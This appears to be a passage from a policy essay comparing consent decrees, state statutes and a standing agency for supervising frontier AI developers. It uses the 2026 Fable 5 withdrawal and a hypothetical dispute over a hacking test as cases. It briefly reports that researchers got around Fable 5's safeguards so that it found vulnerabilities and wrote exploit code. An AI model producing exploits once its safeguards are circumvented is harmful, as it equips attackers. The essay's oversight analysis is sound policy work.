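| OpenAI's 2025 commitments | All except OpenAI | Whatever its own committee overlooks | Any dispute the two states choose not to pursue |
| AI Act commitments | Any that does not supply the European market | Possibly accidents before release | Models that stay outside Europe |

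Chinese developers are the largest gap in a decree's coverage. An American court could act against one that had customers or assets in the United States, but it could do little to inspect a laboratory in Beijing. The EU's AI Act has a stronger claim to jurisdiction because it covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, but the European Commission would have the same difficulty with inspections.

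The states' settlement with the tobacco industry is a better precedent for a decree over American developers. In 1998 the four largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states, and courts in each state entered a consent decree with matching terms. Smaller companies could join, and the states passed laws making those that didn't pay into escrow accounts against future claims, to stop them from undercutting the companies that did.

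The states could offer Anthropic, Google and Meta the same terms as OpenAI and then pass laws imposing comparable duties on developers that refused. OpenAI would have reason to support this, since it has complained about being singled out. But the tobacco companies were facing enormous claims from nearly every state when they signed their settlement. Anthropic has had incidents of its own that prosecutors could cite. A developer with no known escapes would have less to fear from a lawsuit, and the states might need to pass the law before it would agree to the terms.

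## One AI dispute under a decree, a statute and an agency

Any decree over an AI developer would add to existing rules. Europe's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in turnover.

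American states have chosen much smaller penalties. Under California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model at release and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws focus on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. New York's caps are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

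In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier AI law. The law is the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but these do not start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). None of the three states requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

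The federal government has no comparable statute. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities, so it might not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

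| Rule | Fixed or continuing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Continuing | The Commission can inspect a named developer and demand new safeguards |
| California's law | Mostly fixed | The legislature wrote the duties, and the attorney general can sue over a breach |
| New York's law | Continuing from 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules |
| Illinois's law | Fixed, with a repeated check | An outside auditor will check compliance every year |
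| Executive order | Continuing contact without a legal duty | Developers choose whether to give access |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing that order, the administration showed that it could also act without a developer's cooperation. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

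On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own employees. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Sacks thought the flaw could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the withdrawal took very little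 away from attackers, but Anthropic was judging its own product. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, but this did not prevent a dispute three days later.

The order's legal basis was shaky. Commerce used a letter telling one company that it needed an export licence, a tool it had mostly used for computer chips. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but covered foreigners from every country. Commerce had also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and Fable users receive only the model's answers, not the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

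Commerce relaxed the order on June 26 for a list of approved organisations and lifted it on June 30. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The company had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

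That outcome looks a lot like a consent decree. The government threatened Anthropic, the company promised to change, and the government withdrew the threat. But there was no complaint, no public comment and no judge to enforce the promises or protect Anthropic from new demands. A legal technology company that had lost access sued but dropped the case once the models came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether the order was lawful.

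The order was a one-off, but the possibility of another gives companies some reason to follow the voluntary framework. On June 26 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration reportedly cleared a wider launch 12 days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in all but name. The think tank regularly criticizes the president, but its concern about secrecy seems right whoever is in office. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

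The best argument for what Commerce did is that it acted quickly. If Sacks was right about the danger, a few hours could have mattered, and none of the court procedures described so far would have worked as fast.

### A hypothetical dispute over a safety test

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new model in 21 days. In its main safety test, the model tried 20 times to break into a simulated company network and failed every time. An outside reviewer repeats the test with a longer time limit, and the model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts. The developer replies that the reviewer also gave the model a stolen password, which a real attacker might not have.

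Suppose the developer is under a consent decree that a state obtained, with these five terms:

1. Access. The developer must give the reviewer the finished model and its full test records at least 21 days before release.
2. Notice. A reviewer who disputes a test must send the evidence to the developer and the state at least seven days before release.
3. Temporary hold. A notice sent on time blocks the release for 14 days. The judge may extend the hold once, by up to 14 more.
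4. Expert review. Within ten days of the notice, three experts must decide whether the test was adequate. The developer must prove that it was, or run a better one before release. Either side may ask the judge to overrule the experts. If the judge has not ruled when the hold ends, their decision stands.
5. Expiry. These terms end after five years unless the judge finds, on new evidence, that the public still needs them.

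#### Under the decree

The reviewer gets the model on day 0, and its release is planned for day 21. The reviewer objects on day 14, the last day allowed, and the hold runs to day 28. The experts must decide by day 24. They can rerun the test with the longer time limit but without the password.

They should also run it more than 20 times. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the developer's perfect result was weaker evidence than it looked.

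If the experts accept the original test and nobody goes to the judge, the release is a week late. If the judge extends the hold to day 42, the release is three weeks late. Even then, the judge would have only 18 days after the experts' decision, which may be too few. In the Google search case, Judge Mehta took 28 days to decide who could read confidential papers. The parties can't make a judge hurry, but they can agree in advance on what happens if the judge is slow, as they do in the fourth term.

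The loser could appeal to a higher court. The developer would have to keep the model off the market during the appeal unless a court suspended the hold.

These terms require a good test but do not say what result should block a release. The developer could run a better test, find that the model breaks 10% of the time, and release it anyway. The parties would have to agree on a limit when they wrote the decree, which might be harder than agreeing on all five of the other terms.

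#### Under a fixed statute

Under a law like California's, the developer decides whether its own test is good enough. It describes the test in its published report and releases the model on day 21. The reviewer can publish a rebuttal. If the developer lied about the test or broke its own safety framework, the attorney general can sue, but the case might take years, and the model would be on sale throughout.

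A legislature could write a stricter rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that succeeds at a named hacking test. That rule would bind every covered developer and leave little to argue about, but in this dispute the test itself is the problem. If the statute had copied the developer's short time limit, the developer could legally release the model even after the reviewer had shown that the limit hid the danger, until the legislature amended the statute. A yearly audit, as in Illinois, might catch a weak test months after the release.

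#### Under a standing agency

Examiners from ARI's proposed federal regulator would check the developer's tests before the reviewer objected. ARI also proposes that the developer should stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. The agency could make that a condition of every developer's safety framework, and would not need a judge at first.

If the developer refused to wait, officials could issue the 72-hour emergency order in ARI's plan and ask a court to extend it. The order would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period, which is the opposite of what the hypothetical decree does. Both choices are defensible, because an agency's emergency order may rest on one side's evidence, while the decree's experts would already have heard from both sides. An order based on one side's evidence should not last for months because a judge is busy.

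The agency could also lengthen the time limit in every developer's test, which a judge overseeing one company could not do. But the outside reviewer's objection would stop a release only if the agency agreed with it, whereas a notice under the decree stops the release automatically.

| | Decree | Fixed statute | Standing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Three experts, then a judge | The developer, unless the state sues | Officials, with a court reviewing emergency orders |
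| What can they see? | The model and full test records | Published reports, then internal records if the state investigates | Whatever the law lets examiners inspect, all year round |
| How long does it take? | 10 days for the experts, up to 28 with the judge | No wait before release, perhaps years for a lawsuit | Hours for an emergency order, longer for a full decision |
| Who can appeal? | The developer or the state | Either side, after a ruling in the lawsuit | Mainly the developer or the agency, after a court ruling |
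| Does it bind rivals? | No | Yes, if they meet the threshold | Yes, if they meet the threshold |

The two sides in an appeal may also see different evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* lets the government show a judge classified evidence privately in export-control cases. An AI agency with secret tests would probably want the same power. A developer might then lose an appeal without learning what its model had done, which would make the problem hard to fix.

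### Sixty days of negotiation and four models in seven weeks

A decree that copied ASCAP's 60-day negotiation period would be too slow for this dispute. In November 2026 Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Google released four models in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days (49 ÷ 4 = 12.25). At that rate, it would release about five more during a 60-day negotiation (60 ÷ 12.25 = 4.9). If the first model came out on the first day and the last on the final day, the three gaps between releases averaged about 16 days, and Google would release just under four more (60 ÷ 16.3 = 3.7). In either case, the parties could still be negotiating over a model that Google had replaced several times.

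The same calculation shows a difficulty with the hypothetical decree. With 21 days of access before each release, a reviewer would usually be examining one or two Google models at once. If every review lasted the full 42 days, the reviewer would be examining about three.

Seven busy weeks may not be typical, and not every release needs a full review. When several products share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, a reviewer could test that model thoroughly once and then check only what changed. But a small change can matter a great deal. The main technical difference between the Fable 5 that Commerce withdrew and the version that returned was a better filter. The developer would have to list its changes, and the reviewer would need enough access to check the list.

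### Where "use now, settle later" works

The music courts let a customer pay an interim fee and settle the difference later, which should also work fairly well for disputes about the price of access to an AI model. Suppose a start-up pays an interim fee of $2 million a year for a developer's model, and after two years a judge decides that $3 million a year was reasonable. The start-up owes another $2 million plus interest. The developer has lost little by waiting, provided the start-up can still pay. A decree could require a deposit from customers that might go bankrupt.

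But even some access disputes don't fit. A competitor could send a model millions of questions and use the answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. If the judge later ruled that the competitor should never have had access, it could return the money but would probably keep much of what its model had learned. The judge should decide before access begins whether a customer qualifies, and leave only the price for later.

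For a dangerous release, the order has to be reversed, because money can compensate for most delays but not for a disaster. If the hypothetical model would earn $10 million a day, a one-week hold costs the developer at most $70 million and a three-week hold $210 million, and the developer will recover part of that from customers who wait. The decree could create a fund to repay a developer when the experts reject an objection, which would make developers less hostile to short holds. But someone would have to pay into the fund, and a large one might make a state reluctant to support a reasonable objection.

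The harm from a mistaken release depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If people use the model over the internet, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours. That limits the damage but does not undo an attack that has already happened. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back. The judge could therefore let the developer start with a few trusted customers while the experts work, which is roughly what the government arranged for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. A full hold makes most sense for published weights, or where a single use could cause a disaster.

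### A statute that uses court orders

Congress could use both an agency and the courts to supervise AI developers, as American drug regulation already does. The Food and Drug Administration writes manufacturing rules for the whole industry and inspects factories. Most drugmakers never come under a consent decree, but when a company keeps breaking the rules, the agency can sue. The case often ends in a decree that requires outside experts and may stop production until the company complies.

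An AI statute could work much the same way. The agency would set minimum tests for all large developers, inspect each developer and order short emergency holds like those in ARI's plan. If a developer repeatedly hid incidents or ran weak tests, the agency could ask a judge to impose extra terms on that company, like the five above.

In the hypothetical dispute, the agency could stop the release for 72 hours and ask a judge for 14 more days while the experts reran the test. If the experts found the test's time limit too short, the agency could change the rule for every developer, so a rival could not release a similar model based on the same bad test.

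There is some agreement on the emergency power. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Congress needs to create both a credible evaluator and a narrow power to act on its findings, with written reasons, strict time limits and judicial review. The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, even while objecting to the June order, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It is easier to support a law that has not yet been written, but the statement suggests that at least one developer objects to the procedure more than to the power.

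Free speech law gives another reason to keep court orders as part of AI supervision. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any law licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court made the censor prove that a film was unlawful and required a prompt court decision. If similar rules applied to AI models, Congress might not be able to make a developer prove that its test was adequate. A developer could probably still agree to do so in a settlement. The agreement would have to be voluntary, since a judge might object if the government let no one release a model without signing.

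The statute could also help with the problem of rivals. ARI's plan would let states keep stricter rules of their own, so a state could still seek a decree against a developer that met the federal minimum. Developers that wanted to adopt the same holds together might worry about antitrust suits. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Congress could offer developers a similar defence, but approval by a court might be safer because a president could easily use that power to favour particular companies.

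The combined approach would still depend on officials who might be careless or vindictive. The June withdrawal ended before any judge ruled on it, and a 72-hour hold would almost always end before a ruling too. An administration could use a series of short holds to damage a company it disliked and never have to defend one in court. To prevent this, Congress could require officials to publish their reasons within a few days, with security details removed, and let the developer get a ruling even after the hold had ended. It could also bar a second hold on the same model without new evidence.
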